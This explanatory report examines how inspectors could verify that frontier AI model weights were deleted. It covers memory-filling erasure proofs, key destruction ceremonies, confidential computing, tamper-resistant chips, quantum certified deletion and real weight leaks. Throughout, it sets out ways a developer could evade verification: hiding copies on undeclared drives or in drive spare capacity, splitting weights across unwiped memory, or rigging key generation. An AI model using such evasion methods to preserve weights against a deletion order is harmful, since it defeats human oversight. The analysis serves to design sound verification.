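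The team then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 AI chips. Filling 130 GiB takes about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes, but the device has to compute 9.1 trillion labels in total, most of them intermediate ones that it doesn't keep. At the measured rate of 40.9 million hashes a second, this would take about 61 hours.

The engineers cut the time by dividing the memory into chunks, each with a smaller graph. The scaffolding per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size, so shrinking the graph from 4.4 billion labels to 65,536 cuts the scaffolding per label to about a quarter. Separate processor threads can also work on different chunks at once. samdorey scales the results up to a compute tray, one of the servers in a rack of Nvidia's GB200 system, and estimates that wiping its main memory and its AI chips' memory would take 43 minutes.

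Chunks can't be arbitrarily small, because a small graph is quicker to recompute. Amodo assumed that an answer takes one millisecond, in which its processor could compute 40,900 hashes. It therefore chose graphs in which recomputing a missing label takes at least 65,536 hashes, a margin of only 1.6. The hashes must be computed one after another, so extra processors wouldn't help a cheat, but a single processor 1.6 times as fast would. A stricter time limit would fix this. According to samdorey, looking up a label takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast network switches add only microseconds. With a limit of 10 microseconds, Amodo's processor could compute about 409 hashes and the margin would be 160.

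The security proof also has a gap at this scale. The bound is tight only for an attacker that never guesses. For an unrestricted attacker, Bursuc and colleagues subtract a few bits from the effective length of each label, and more for larger memories and faster processors. With Amodo's figures, the loss is about 47 of 256 bits, so the proof cannot rule out a cheat that fills only 82% of the memory. This does not demonstrate a way to cheat, and Bursuc and colleagues leave closing the gap to future work. Longer labels would narrow it.

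Amodo corrected its first results because its original post left out part of the requirement that the device store only labels that are hard to recompute. This omission presumably made the wipes look faster than they would be. The 61-hour and 43-minute figures come from the corrected version.

### The disks are the slow part

The 43 minutes do not include the time needed to fill disks. The team filled a 1 TB solid-state drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB a second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB, because such drives have a small fast area and a much larger slow one. Filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB a second. From this, samdorey estimates that filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this.

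For a one-off deletion, a day per server is acceptable. The fast result is less useful here, because an inspector on site could clear main memory and the AI chips' memory by having the servers unplugged. The weights would survive on the disks, where the proof is weaker than it is for main memory because it can fill only the space that the drive makes available. A developer that had altered the drive's internal software could hide data in the spare capacity that users cannot address. In NIST's guidelines, filling a drive this way is closer to a "clear" than to a "purge".

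### How small remainders add up

Even an honest machine can't wipe all of its memory, because the wiping program, the operating system and the AI chips' drivers need some of it to run. Samdorey expects that a minimal version of Linux could keep the unwiped memory below 1 GiB, but this is a target, and fitting the drivers into such a small system still needs work.

One GiB is less than 0.01% of a tray with 15 TB of storage, but a developer could split a model across the unwiped GiB on many trays and reassemble it after the inspectors left. Weights totalling 2 TB would fit on 1,863 trays, and a 0.5 TB compressed version would fit on 466. A data centre with 10,000 trays would have 10.7 TB of unwiped space, enough for five full-size copies.

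In practice it would have less room than this, because the remainder has to contain working software. The verifier could also reduce the risk by supplying that software itself, so that it knew what every byte should be, and by cutting the power to all the machines as soon as the wipe ended. Cutting the power would erase fragments in main memory, but not those in chips that keep their data without power, such as the chips that store a machine's start-up software.

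### Wiping every device at once

If an inspector wipes two servers one after the other, a developer can keep the weights on the second server until the first has passed, then copy them back to the first before the second is wiped. Both servers pass, but the developer still has the model. The same trick works between two disks in one server, so Amodo's method labels all of a machine's memory and disk space before the challenges begin, then draws the challenges at random from both.

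A time limit cannot rule out help from another machine in the same data centre. Light in an optical fibre could travel about 100 km and back in a millisecond, and about 1 km and back in 10 microseconds. A 10-microsecond limit therefore rules out a helper in another town but not one in the next rack. Unless the verifier can disconnect the machines or monitor the traffic between them with network taps, all machines that can exchange data must hold their filling at the same time, each generated from its own seed. This includes network switches, which also have memory. samdorey lists wiping them among the unsolved problems.

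Doing this across a whole site need not take longer than on one server, since each server computes its own filler data. But it would be more disruptive, because the whole site would have to stop for a day or more, and every other customer's data would have to be moved elsewhere first. Sending random data from outside instead would add to the delay. Samdorey puts the storage of a single rack at 500 TB, which would take two to three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link.

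### One device, not every copy

A successful proof supports the easiest of the three claims about deletion, that this device no longer holds the weights. It does not show what the device held before, so a developer could present inspectors with servers that never held the model instead of the ones that did. To conclude that every declared copy is gone, the verifier would need separate evidence that those copies were on the machines it wiped. It would also need another method for backup tapes kept offline and for write-once storage, since a protocol that works by overwriting cannot be run on them.

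The proof has even less bearing on whether a copy exists elsewhere. A developer could copy the model to an undeclared drive, unplug the drive, and then follow the protocol honestly on every server it owns.

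## Can destroying an encryption key stand in for destroying the weights?

If a developer has encrypted every copy of the weights and destroys the only key, all the copies become unreadable at once, including any the developer forgot to declare. This works even for copies that overwriting cannot reach, such as those on a backup tape in a vault or a drive locked against deletion for seven years. Engineers call the method crypto-shredding, or cryptographic erase when they apply it to a storage device.

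### A key that locks another key

Companies usually use two layers of keys:

1. The developer generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them on request without revealing them, encrypts the data key under a master key. This is called wrapping.
3. The developer stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights and erases the unwrapped one.
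4. Whenever a server needs to load the model, the module unwraps the data key for it.
5. To delete the model, the developer destroys the master key in every module that holds it.

After the last step, the snapshots, replicas and tapes still contain the encrypted file and the wrapped data key, but nobody can unwrap that key. Chandramouli and Hibbard note in their July 2025 draft that a cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive. The method can also remove one model from a shared drive if each model has its own key.

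A typical master key is 32 bytes long, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB. This makes the key far easier to destroy but also to hide. An engineer could write it on a card as 64 characters. Nobody would need to hide the encrypted file, because everyone would assume it was worthless. A deletion agreement should therefore also require the developer to wipe every encrypted copy it can find, so that fewer copies remain for someone with a stolen or hidden key to decrypt.

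### NIST's conditions

Because a cryptographic erase leaves the stored data untouched, an inspector cannot confirm it by examining the drive. The evidence has to come from how the owner handled the keys. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest considering the method when:

- the owner encrypted all the data, including virtual copies, before storing it;
- the owner knows where the keys are and can sanitise those locations;
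- the owner sanitises every copy of the keys that encrypted the data;
- the owner can also sanitise any keys used to wrap them;
- the user can clearly identify the device's commands for the erasure.

They advise against relying on key destruction if sensitive data was on the device before encryption began, or if nobody knows whether it was. They are also wary of keys that someone has backed up or deposited with a third party, and of encryption software that keeps its keys in ordinary files. In those cases they want strong evidence of how the owner managed the keys, or a second method of erasure.

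According to its publication notice, NIST's final guideline (2025) widened the types of key that owners may use for this purpose and clarified when keys managed outside the device might be acceptable. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, says the guideline requires owners to sanitise all related keys and keep detailed records of the operation.

The requirement to encrypt first is the hardest condition for an existing frontier model to meet. If the developer trained it in the usual way, unencrypted weights were on the training cluster, in checkpoints and on the research teams' machines. Encrypting the surviving files now and then destroying the key would prove nothing about copies made earlier.

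The encryption also has to hold for as long as anyone keeps the encrypted file. With a sound cipher and a truly random 256-bit key, a billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. But if the developer rigged the random number generator to produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, one of those computers could try them all in about 18 minutes. The key would look random to an inspector, and the developer could destroy it on camera and later recover it by searching those 2⁴⁰ keys.

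### How ICANN destroys its key hardware

The most thoroughly documented key ceremonies protect the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. The system's root key authenticates the keys below it. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the root key in HSMs at two sites, in Virginia and California. Roughly every three months, it takes HSMs out of their safes and uses them to sign the next quarter's working keys. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that one purpose of the ceremony is to let participants witness the process openly.

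Staff work through a printed script, checking serial numbers and tamper-evident bags against the record of the previous ceremony. They cannot activate the modules without at least three crypto officers, trusted outsiders who control the necessary smart cards. Anyone can watch online, and *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025), an announcement from IANA, the ICANN function that runs the ceremonies, also offers a few places to observers in person. Staff note any departure from the script. Departures are common enough that a crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, remarked that ceremony 57 was the first in two years without one.

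On 12 August 2026, ICANN destroyed two modules, 5W and 6W, as part of a ceremony in California. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the evidence for download:

- the script as planned, and a copy annotated during the ceremony;
- footage from three audit cameras;
- logs from the signing computer and from another module, 7W;
- the computer's operating system, with its SHA-256 hash;
- a certificate stating that the modules' critical components were destroyed.

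An outsider can compare the script with the footage and check that the published operating system matches its hash. The outsider still has to trust that the modules on camera contained what ICANN says they did, and that nobody had exported a key from them years before.

Small gaps matter in such a record. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) covers the destruction of two more modules in Virginia on 30 April, but the certificates' file names are dated 1 May, which may only be when someone scanned them. If the modules had held the key to a dangerous model, a rival government would want to know where the parts had been overnight.

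These ceremonies retired hardware, but the root key still existed. A timetable presented to DNS-OARC, a forum for DNS operators, sets the revocation of the older of the two current root keys for January 2027, months after ICANN destroyed all four modules. Witnesses can therefore see a device genuinely destroyed while the key survives in another.

Deleting a root key takes longer because each site has its own copies. In an email announcing the deletion of the key ICANN had used since 2010, Prangnell (2019) scheduled the deletion for 16 May in Virginia and 14 August in California, so the key would still exist for the three months in between. Prangnell also considered whether anyone might need the key later, for example to help devices that had been offline catch up, and found no strong indication that they would.

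### Two other ways to destroy a secret

Before the cryptocurrency Zcash launched in 2016, it needed public parameters derived from a secret number, and anyone who knew the whole number could have counterfeited coins. Six people in different places each generated a piece of the number and were supposed to destroy it afterwards. The scheme was secure if at least one of them did so. A later round involved dozens of people, which made it less likely that all of them would cheat or be hacked.

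Outsiders could check the mathematics of the published parameters, but they had to trust that at least one participant was honest and competent, and that the design was sound. In 2018 Zcash's engineers found a flaw in the original scheme that would have let someone counterfeit coins using the ceremony's public transcript, even if every participant had destroyed their secrets. They replaced the scheme before disclosing the flaw.

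Apple uses hardware security modules (HSMs) to protect the keys that let customers recover their stored passwords. Apple says it destroyed the administrator cards needed to change the modules' firmware, so that not even its own staff could reprogram the modules to release the keys. A senior Apple security engineer told a 2016 conference that the company had put the cards through a blender. Outsiders have only Apple's word that it destroyed every card and that the firmware was sound at the time.

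### A ceremony for a frontier model

A deletion ceremony could combine all three approaches, with ICANN's public record, Zcash's division of the secret and Apple's destruction of the administrator cards. The parties would divide the master key *K* into random shares, for example so that

*K* = *s*₁ ⊕ *s*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *s*ₙ

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Someone with all the shares but one learns nothing about the key, since the missing share could turn the others into any key at all. One party can therefore make the key unrecoverable by destroying its share, provided that no complete copy exists.

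But one lost card could also destroy a model worth billions of dollars, which a developer is unlikely to accept. A threshold scheme reduces this risk because any *k* of the *n* shares can recover the key. To destroy the key, the parties then have to destroy at least *n* − *k* + 1 shares.

| Shares needed to recover the key | Shares the parties can lose safely | Shares they must destroy to delete the model |
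|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 of 5 | 3 | 4 |

With a three-of-five split, the deletion fails if three parties secretly keep their shares and pool them. The shareholders should therefore be rivals with little reason to help one another. The ceremony could run as follows:

1. Before training starts, five parties feed random numbers into a set of HSMs. They might be the developer, its government, two rival governments and an international inspectorate. The modules combine the numbers into a master key and give each party one share on a smart card. If the modules work properly, one party's honest random numbers are enough to make the key unpredictable.
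2. The parties record each module's serial number and a hash of its firmware, then destroy the administrator cards. From then on, the modules log every key they unwrap or copy.
3. When a deletion order arrives, the developer shuts down every server that runs the model. Inspectors confirm that the power is off and check the local disks.
4. The parties bring together every module and card on the inventory. On one isolated server that they have inspected, they use the master key to load the model from an archived encrypted copy, and check that it performs like the deployed version.
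5. They cut the server's power, order every module to erase its keys, and melt the modules' memory chips. Each party destroys its own card in front of the others.
6. They publish the inventory, the annotated script, the footage and the logs. The developer then wipes the encrypted files.

The test in step 4 prevents the developer from staging the ceremony with a key to a worthless file, but it cannot reveal a module missing from the inventory. Complete logs would help because they should show whether anyone ever copied the master key to another device, though only if the firmware recorded every such copy.

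### The weights have to be decrypted to run

The ceremony is harder to rely on when a fleet of servers is running the model. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a 2 TB model, each spread across 25 chips, so that 25,000 chips hold unencrypted weights. If the parties destroy the master key while the fleet is running, each copy keeps answering questions until its servers restart. Until then, an engineer with sufficient access could save the weights from chip memory to a drive. The developer therefore has to shut down the fleet before the ceremony, and even then inspectors cannot tell whether anyone saved the weights earlier.

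There is no practical way yet to avoid this decryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) says that methods for computing on encrypted data are not mature enough to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed. It proposes confidential computing instead, in which special hardware isolates the decrypted weights from the rest of the machine. In its reference design, an approved program starts inside a protected area of the server called an enclave. The hardware then attests to the program by signing a statement that identifies it. A key service checks this statement before releasing the data key in a form that only that enclave can read.

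This design protects the owner's weights from cloud companies and thieves, but in a verified deletion the owner is a party that might cheat. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a cloud company runs the key service, an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account could gain access simply by changing a policy. A developer planning to cheat already has that account. It could unwrap the data key once, save it, and still take part honestly in destroying the master key a year later. For models that need the strongest protection, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it.

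The messages that deliver the data key could also outlast the master key. The service encrypts each one with a temporary public key, and the message passes through software outside the enclave, where the developer could record it. If a quantum computer later broke the public-key encryption, the developer could recover the data key from the recording, even after the parties had melted the modules. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

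Before the developer prepares a model for this system, the weights are normally unencrypted, because training happened outside protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. The developer can secure the training servers as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted files immediately after encrypting them, but someone must then verify that they were destroyed. Alternatively, it can train the model inside protected hardware, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights. This second remedy would satisfy NIST's condition about encrypting first. The paper does not cover the design of such a training system or the security of the links between AI chips.

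### What the Weight Custody Manifest has shown

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an early version of an open standard for this kind of key control in September 2026. Its Weight Custody Manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the programs allowed to decrypt them. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key-release service both sign it. In Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes a public example in which the service released a placeholder key to an approved program, then refused to release it after the program's fingerprint changed.

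The public example tests the rules for releasing a key but not the hardware that is supposed to protect it. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the example runs in one ordinary Python process on made-up attestation evidence. The accompanying test suite passes all 91 of its checks, but it also uses made-up evidence and skips the cryptographic verification of AI chips. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 AI chip and on AMD and Intel servers. That test is more relevant, but outsiders cannot repeat it with the public example alone.

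A server must renew its permission at set intervals or else stop serving the model and wipe its key. If the custodian were an international inspectorate, it could shut down a compliant fleet by refusing to renew. But Siddique cautions that a change of state in the software does not prove that a production server has cleared the key from its memory. He also notes that approving a program does not remove any function it has for exporting the weights, so inspectors would need to review the program itself.

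The developer also has physical possession of the chips, or can pay someone who does. Researchers have published physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and Pogorelec points out that a signature can be valid even if an attacker has extracted the signing key. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that current protections were not built for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a secure weight module, a device that would store the weights and do all computation on them inside one tamper-resistant boundary. If the weights never left such modules, inspectors could count and destroy the modules much as they would missiles.

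### Chips that encrypt whatever leaves them

Under a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), the controls would be built into AI chips from the start. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a second, open-source processor that controls all data going in and out. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, it wipes its secrets and permanently disables the chip.

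The second processor could release a large model's weights only after encrypting them for other chips of the same kind. A developer could then keep any number of backups, but none would work on ordinary hardware. Petrie and colleagues also suggest allowing fast backups that only the original cluster can decrypt. To delete such a model, inspectors would need to destroy the keys in a known set of chips, after which any undeclared backup would be useless.

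The chips could also require a software update every three months, approved by an agreed number of parties, and stop working without it. In principle, those parties could use an update to withdraw a model's keys everywhere. But to guard against overreach, Petrie and colleagues also suggest letting owners return permanently to a minimal set of rules. A deletion system would have to ensure that this did not restore access to a deleted model.

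Nobody could have used such chips to train today's models, and in 2024 Petrie and colleagues expected development to take several years. Sealing a chip makes it harder to cool. They calculated that a 700-watt chip cooled through 2 cm of copper would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of its enclosure. They planned a prototype costing under $5,000, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. They also did not know whether a government could break into the best existing enclosures, or how much that would cost per device.

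Two later reports develop the idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that would let one control processor manage several AI chips in a single enclosure, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares options ranging from software changes to custom hardware. Options that can be deployed sooner matter because any model trained before such protection is in place may already have left an unencrypted copy somewhere.

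## Can cryptography prove that no copy exists anywhere else?

Neither wiping a server nor destroying a key proves that the developer didn't copy the weights beforehand. A short argument shows that no cryptographic protocol can prove this for ordinary files, even though cryptographers can prove other facts about data they never see.

### The copying argument

Suppose a verifier designs a deletion test, with no limit on the number of questions or the mathematics it uses. An honest developer passes by following a procedure *H*, which answers the questions and erases the weights. A dishonest developer first hides a copy on an unplugged drive, then follows *H* exactly, using the same machines and files as the honest developer.

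Once the test starts, the two developers behave identically. The transcript, meaning the full record of messages between developer and verifier, therefore has the same probability distribution in both cases. The verifier reaches its verdict from the transcript, so

Pr(pass | copied first) = Pr(pass | honest)

If every honest developer passes a test, so will every developer that copied the weights before deleting them. If the verifier makes the test strict enough to fail 90% of developers that kept a copy, it will also fail 90% of honest ones. Extra rounds of testing and faster computers don't help. Neither does inspecting the declared machines, because they end up in the same state whether or not the developer kept a copy.

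Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) explain in *Proving Erasure* that the problem arises because nobody can detect the copying of classical information, meaning ordinary bits. Kundu and Tan (2022) point out in *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* that a certificate of deletion for such data can show at most that one copy is gone. Even an honest developer therefore cannot prove that it kept no other copy, because a cheat could give the same answers in the test.

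### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the data can be copied, and that the developer once held the weights in readable form, had a chance to copy them unobserved, and had somewhere to put the copy. Each practical scheme tries to make one of these assumptions false.

| Assumption | How a scheme tries to remove it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has storage outside the test | Fill all the memory of a device of known size | Undeclared devices |
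| The developer held readable weights | Encrypt the weights from the start of training, then destroy the key | Any moment when someone could save the decrypted weights |
| Nobody was watching when it made the copy | Monitor every machine that handles the weights | Any lapse in the monitoring |
| The data can be copied | Store the data in quantum states | Data that already exists as ordinary bits |

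*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes proofs of secure erasure, the method in the first row, as a limited form of deletion. Monitoring, by contrast, produces evidence from before the test. A log showing a 2 TB transfer the night before would distinguish the two developers even though their transcripts match.

Quantum schemes go further than the others, since they rely on data that physics prevents anyone from copying.

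### How to delete a quantum message

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and a single photon can serve as one. A sender can write a bit into a qubit in either of two ways, called the computational basis and the Hadamard basis. To read the bit, the recipient has to measure the qubit in one of these bases. Measuring in the basis the sender used gives the correct bit, but measuring in the other gives a random bit and destroys the original. A recipient who doesn't know the sender's basis can't avoid this by copying the qubit first, because the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics rules out copying an unknown quantum state.

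Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, turned this into an encryption scheme in which the recipient can prove they have given up the ability to read a message. The example below follows a simpler version from Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, and uses eight qubits to send one secret bit, 0. C stands for the computational basis and H for the Hadamard basis.

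| Qubit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's basis | C | H | H | C | C | H | C | H |
| Sender's bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result if the recipient deletes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sender combines the four C bits: 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. It uses the result to mask the message, 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. The masked bit and the list of bases form the key, which the sender keeps for now. The recipient gets only the qubits and has two options:

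- **Read.** The recipient waits for the key, measures qubits 1, 4, 5 and 7 in the computational basis, combines the results and removes the mask.
- **Delete.** The recipient measures all eight qubits in the Hadamard basis and sends back the results, 00111100, as a certificate. The sender looks only at qubits 2, 3, 6 and 8. They should read 0110, and they do.

Deleting scrambles the four C bits, so the key is useless to the recipient afterwards. A dishonest recipient might measure everything in the computational basis, save the results until the key arrives and make up a certificate. They would have to guess four check bits and would succeed one time in 16. With 128 check bits, their chance would be about 3 in 10³⁹. Broadbent and Islam proved their full scheme secure against every possible strategy, however much computing power the recipient has. The scheme also tolerates some noise in the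 equipment.

A cheating server might also measure only a few qubits and hope to miss the check bits. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf had independently proposed a similar scheme that was open to this attack because each qubit outside the checks carried a bit of the message itself. With a million message bits and 1,000 check bits, a server that read one qubit would still pass 99.95% of the time. Broadbent and Islam prevent this by masking the message with a hash of all the C bits, so knowing a few of them reveals practically nothing about the message.

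### Public keys and lasting deletion

Each key in Broadbent and Islam's scheme works only once, so someone who stores a thousand files must keep a thousand keys. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues, 2021) solves this by encrypting the one-time key with a public-key system and sending it along with the qubits. The user then needs only one private key.

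A recipient could keep the encrypted one-time key until someone breaks the public-key system. But Bartusek and Khurana proved that in their scheme, a recipient who could not break the encryption before producing a valid certificate cannot recover the message later with any amount of computing power. Researchers call this guarantee everlasting security. Breaking the encryption later would reveal the mask and the bases, but the recipient would no longer have the qubits they apply to.

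The method also works with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. A server could process a client's encrypted data and then prove that it had deleted the data. The proof relies on the server behaving honestly during the computation, but it still holds if the server turns malicious afterwards.

Kundu and Tan's protocol addresses another worry, that someone has tampered with the quantum equipment. The two parties' devices play a game that ordinary devices can win at most eight times in nine, but quantum devices can win every time. The scores show whether the devices are working properly, which would be useful to rival governments that did not trust each other's hardware.

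### A client without quantum hardware

In most of these schemes the sender has to transmit qubits. Sending instructions for preparing the qubits would be much easier, but the recipient could follow the instructions repeatedly and make as many copies as it liked, as Kalai, Khurana and Raizes (2026) explain in *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash*. Hiroka and colleagues found ways around this problem in 2021, but only by using an idealised model of hash functions or making unusually strong assumptions.

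In September 2026, Kalai and Raizes, in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026), gave a method that needs only a standard assumption. In outline, it works like this for each bit of the message:

1. The client sends the server a function that gives the same output for two different inputs. Finding both inputs is infeasible without a secret that the client keeps.
2. The server runs the function on a quantum combination of all possible inputs and measures the output. It is left with a combination of the two inputs that produce that output. It cannot make a second one by starting again, because it would almost certainly get a different output.
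3. Through a further exchange, the client and server attach a hidden plus or minus sign to the combination. The client works out the sign and uses it to mask the message.
4. To delete the message, the server measures the combination. It obtains one of the two inputs, which serves as the certificate, and the measurement destroys the sign.

Anyone can check the certificate by running the function on it. The client can also retrieve its data in a way that deletes that data from the server. The method is secure if learning with errors is hard even for quantum computers. Learning with errors is the problem of solving a large set of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors.

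This approach loses the everlasting guarantee. The ordinary communication between client and server determines the quantum state, and the server can keep a record of that communication. With unlimited computing power, the server could work out the state from the record and recover the message.

The client can also check that nobody has stolen the encrypted data, using a technique introduced in *Proofs of No Intrusion* (2025). The server shows that it could produce a valid deletion certificate but does not measure it, so the data survive. If the check succeeds, no thief could decrypt the data even with the key. *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing It* (2026) extends the technique to more encryption schemes.

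### The laboratory demonstration

Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi (2023) carried out the first experimental test in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion*. They sent single photons and encoded the data in the twist of the light wave, using two, four or eight possible states per photon. More states let each photon carry more data but also produced more errors.

| States per photon | Error rate | Highest tolerable error rate | Message bits per message photon |
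|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96% | 11.00% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 18.93% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 7.2% | 24.70% | 1.85 |

The errors were well within the limits, but only about 1,000 photons a second passed through the apparatus. Even if every photon had carried message data at the best rate in the table, sending a 2 TB weights file would have taken about 270 years.

The experiment also had no quantum memory, a device that stores quantum states for later use, so the recipient had to choose between reading and deleting each photon as it arrived. Hufnagel and colleagues showed that the measurements work, but they did not store a message and delete it later. A backup service would have to preserve the states for months or years.

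Theorists have made more progress on reducing the number of qubits. Earlier schemes that offered everlasting security without relying on idealised hash functions needed on the order of 100 qubits per message bit at common security levels, or more than 10¹⁵ for a 2 TB file. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to little more than one qubit per bit for long messages, or about 1.6 × 10¹³ for the same file.

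A developer could avoid most of this work by encrypting the weights with ordinary encryption and putting only the 256-bit key into quantum form. At the laboratory's rate, encoding the key would take less than a second. As with crypto-shredding, though, the weights would be safe only as long as the ordinary encryption remained unbroken.

### Why this does not help with a model in use

Certified deletion would not work for a developer's own model even with better hardware, because the guarantee covers only a recipient who has not yet been able to read the message. In the eight-qubit example, a recipient who got the key early could measure qubits 1, 4, 5 and 7 in the computational basis and the others in the Hadamard basis. The recipient would learn the message and would still pass the check after filling the four gaps in the certificate with random bits. Hiroka and colleagues call this kind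 of attack "unavoidable".

A developer is in an even stronger position than that recipient, because it produced the weights itself and has held them as ordinary numbers since training. Encrypting them or converting them to quantum form now would be too late. In these schemes, the developer would be the sender, who writes the message and checks the certificate. Certified deletion could one day help a developer confirm that a storage company had given up an encrypted backup, but it would not help a regulator check the developer.

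Lending a revocable key has the same problem. Kalai and colleagues show how a lender without quantum hardware could confirm that a borrower had given up a quantum decryption key. But a borrower that had used the key to load a model could have saved the decrypted weights.

*Software with Certified Deletion*, by Bartusek, Goyal and colleagues, is the closest theoretical work to a model that can be used and then provably deleted. They ask whether someone can run a program and later prove that they deleted it. This is impossible with ordinary information, but they propose quantum constructions. One of them turns the program into a quantum state that people can run but not read, and depends on a very powerful form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. A frontier model protected this way would have to run on a quantum computer, and whoever wrote the original program would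 still have it.

### What an honest system has to do

In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) assumed that an organisation is honest and asked what it must do to delete someone's data properly. Their standard, deletion-compliance, compares a real case, in which a person gives the organisation data and later asks it to delete them, with an ideal case, in which the person never provided the data. The organisation complies if the contents of its memory after the deletion, together with everything it has communicated to others, have the same or nearly the same probability distribution in both cases.

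This is a demanding standard. If an organisation stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file can reveal its size and perhaps its owner. The organisation also has to remove information it derived from the data, and it cannot pass the data to anyone else, because it could not guarantee that the recipient would delete them. Garg and colleagues describe a looser version for organisations that share data but make reasonable efforts to forward deletion requests. Both versions require the organisation to track where the data are and how it has used them.

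Applied literally to weights, the standard would require a developer's systems to look as if it had never trained the model. Stored test results and past answers to customers would violate it, so a deletion order would have to list the by-products that may remain. Engineers could still use the idea to test their deletion software by setting up two identical systems, storing and deleting a dummy model on one, and comparing the two. Any difference might point to a forgotten snapshot or log.

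A developer with a secret drive would fail the standard, because the drive is part of its memory. But outsiders can examine only the memory they know about. Garg and colleagues do not offer a way to prove compliance to outsiders, and they consider such a proof impossible in general, except possibly where storage is limited or the data are quantum. Inspectors would have to find the drive, or someone who knows about it, to catch a dishonest developer.

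## Could an insider, a customer or a thief hold a copy, and could inspectors find it?

A developer that wipes every machine it owns may still be wrong to say the model is gone, because someone else may have a copy. Employees, contractors, early customers and hosting companies all handle weights, and any of them can leak or lose a copy before the developer deletes its own in good faith. Whether the developer knows about such a copy has depended largely on what the person who took it did next.

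### Two leaks that became public

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Meta knew that outside researchers held copies, but it couldn't see what they did with the files. The leak became known because the link was public, and Meta would probably never have found out if a researcher had only passed the weights to one friend.

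In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a link on the same board to a model called Miqu-1-70B. The Decoder reported that in most early tests it equalled or beat the strongest open model from Mistral, a French AI developer, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. VentureBeat reported that users wondered whether Mistral had leaked the model on purpose or an employee or customer had done so without permission. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few customers.

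The leaked version was quantised, so its hash would not have matched that of the full-precision weights. It also carried a watermark, an identifying mark hidden in the model. If a developer gives each customer a different watermark, it can trace a leaked file to the customer who had it. But reading a watermark requires the file, or at least the ability to query the model, so the watermark would not have alerted Mistral to a copy that the employee kept at home.

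Both leakers wanted other people to have the model. A thief who wants to keep it to themselves has good reason to stay quiet, so the public cases are a poor guide to how often weights are leaked or stolen.

Unauthorised use can also continue until someone reveals it. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story, which relied on a person familiar with the matter. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported that person's account. Such access is less serious than a stolen copy of the weights because the developer can cut it off, although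 users may already have collected outputs to train another model.

### What "no evidence" rests on

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, so it stores weights that belong to other companies. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The company's first bulletin, from 9 October (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*), reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

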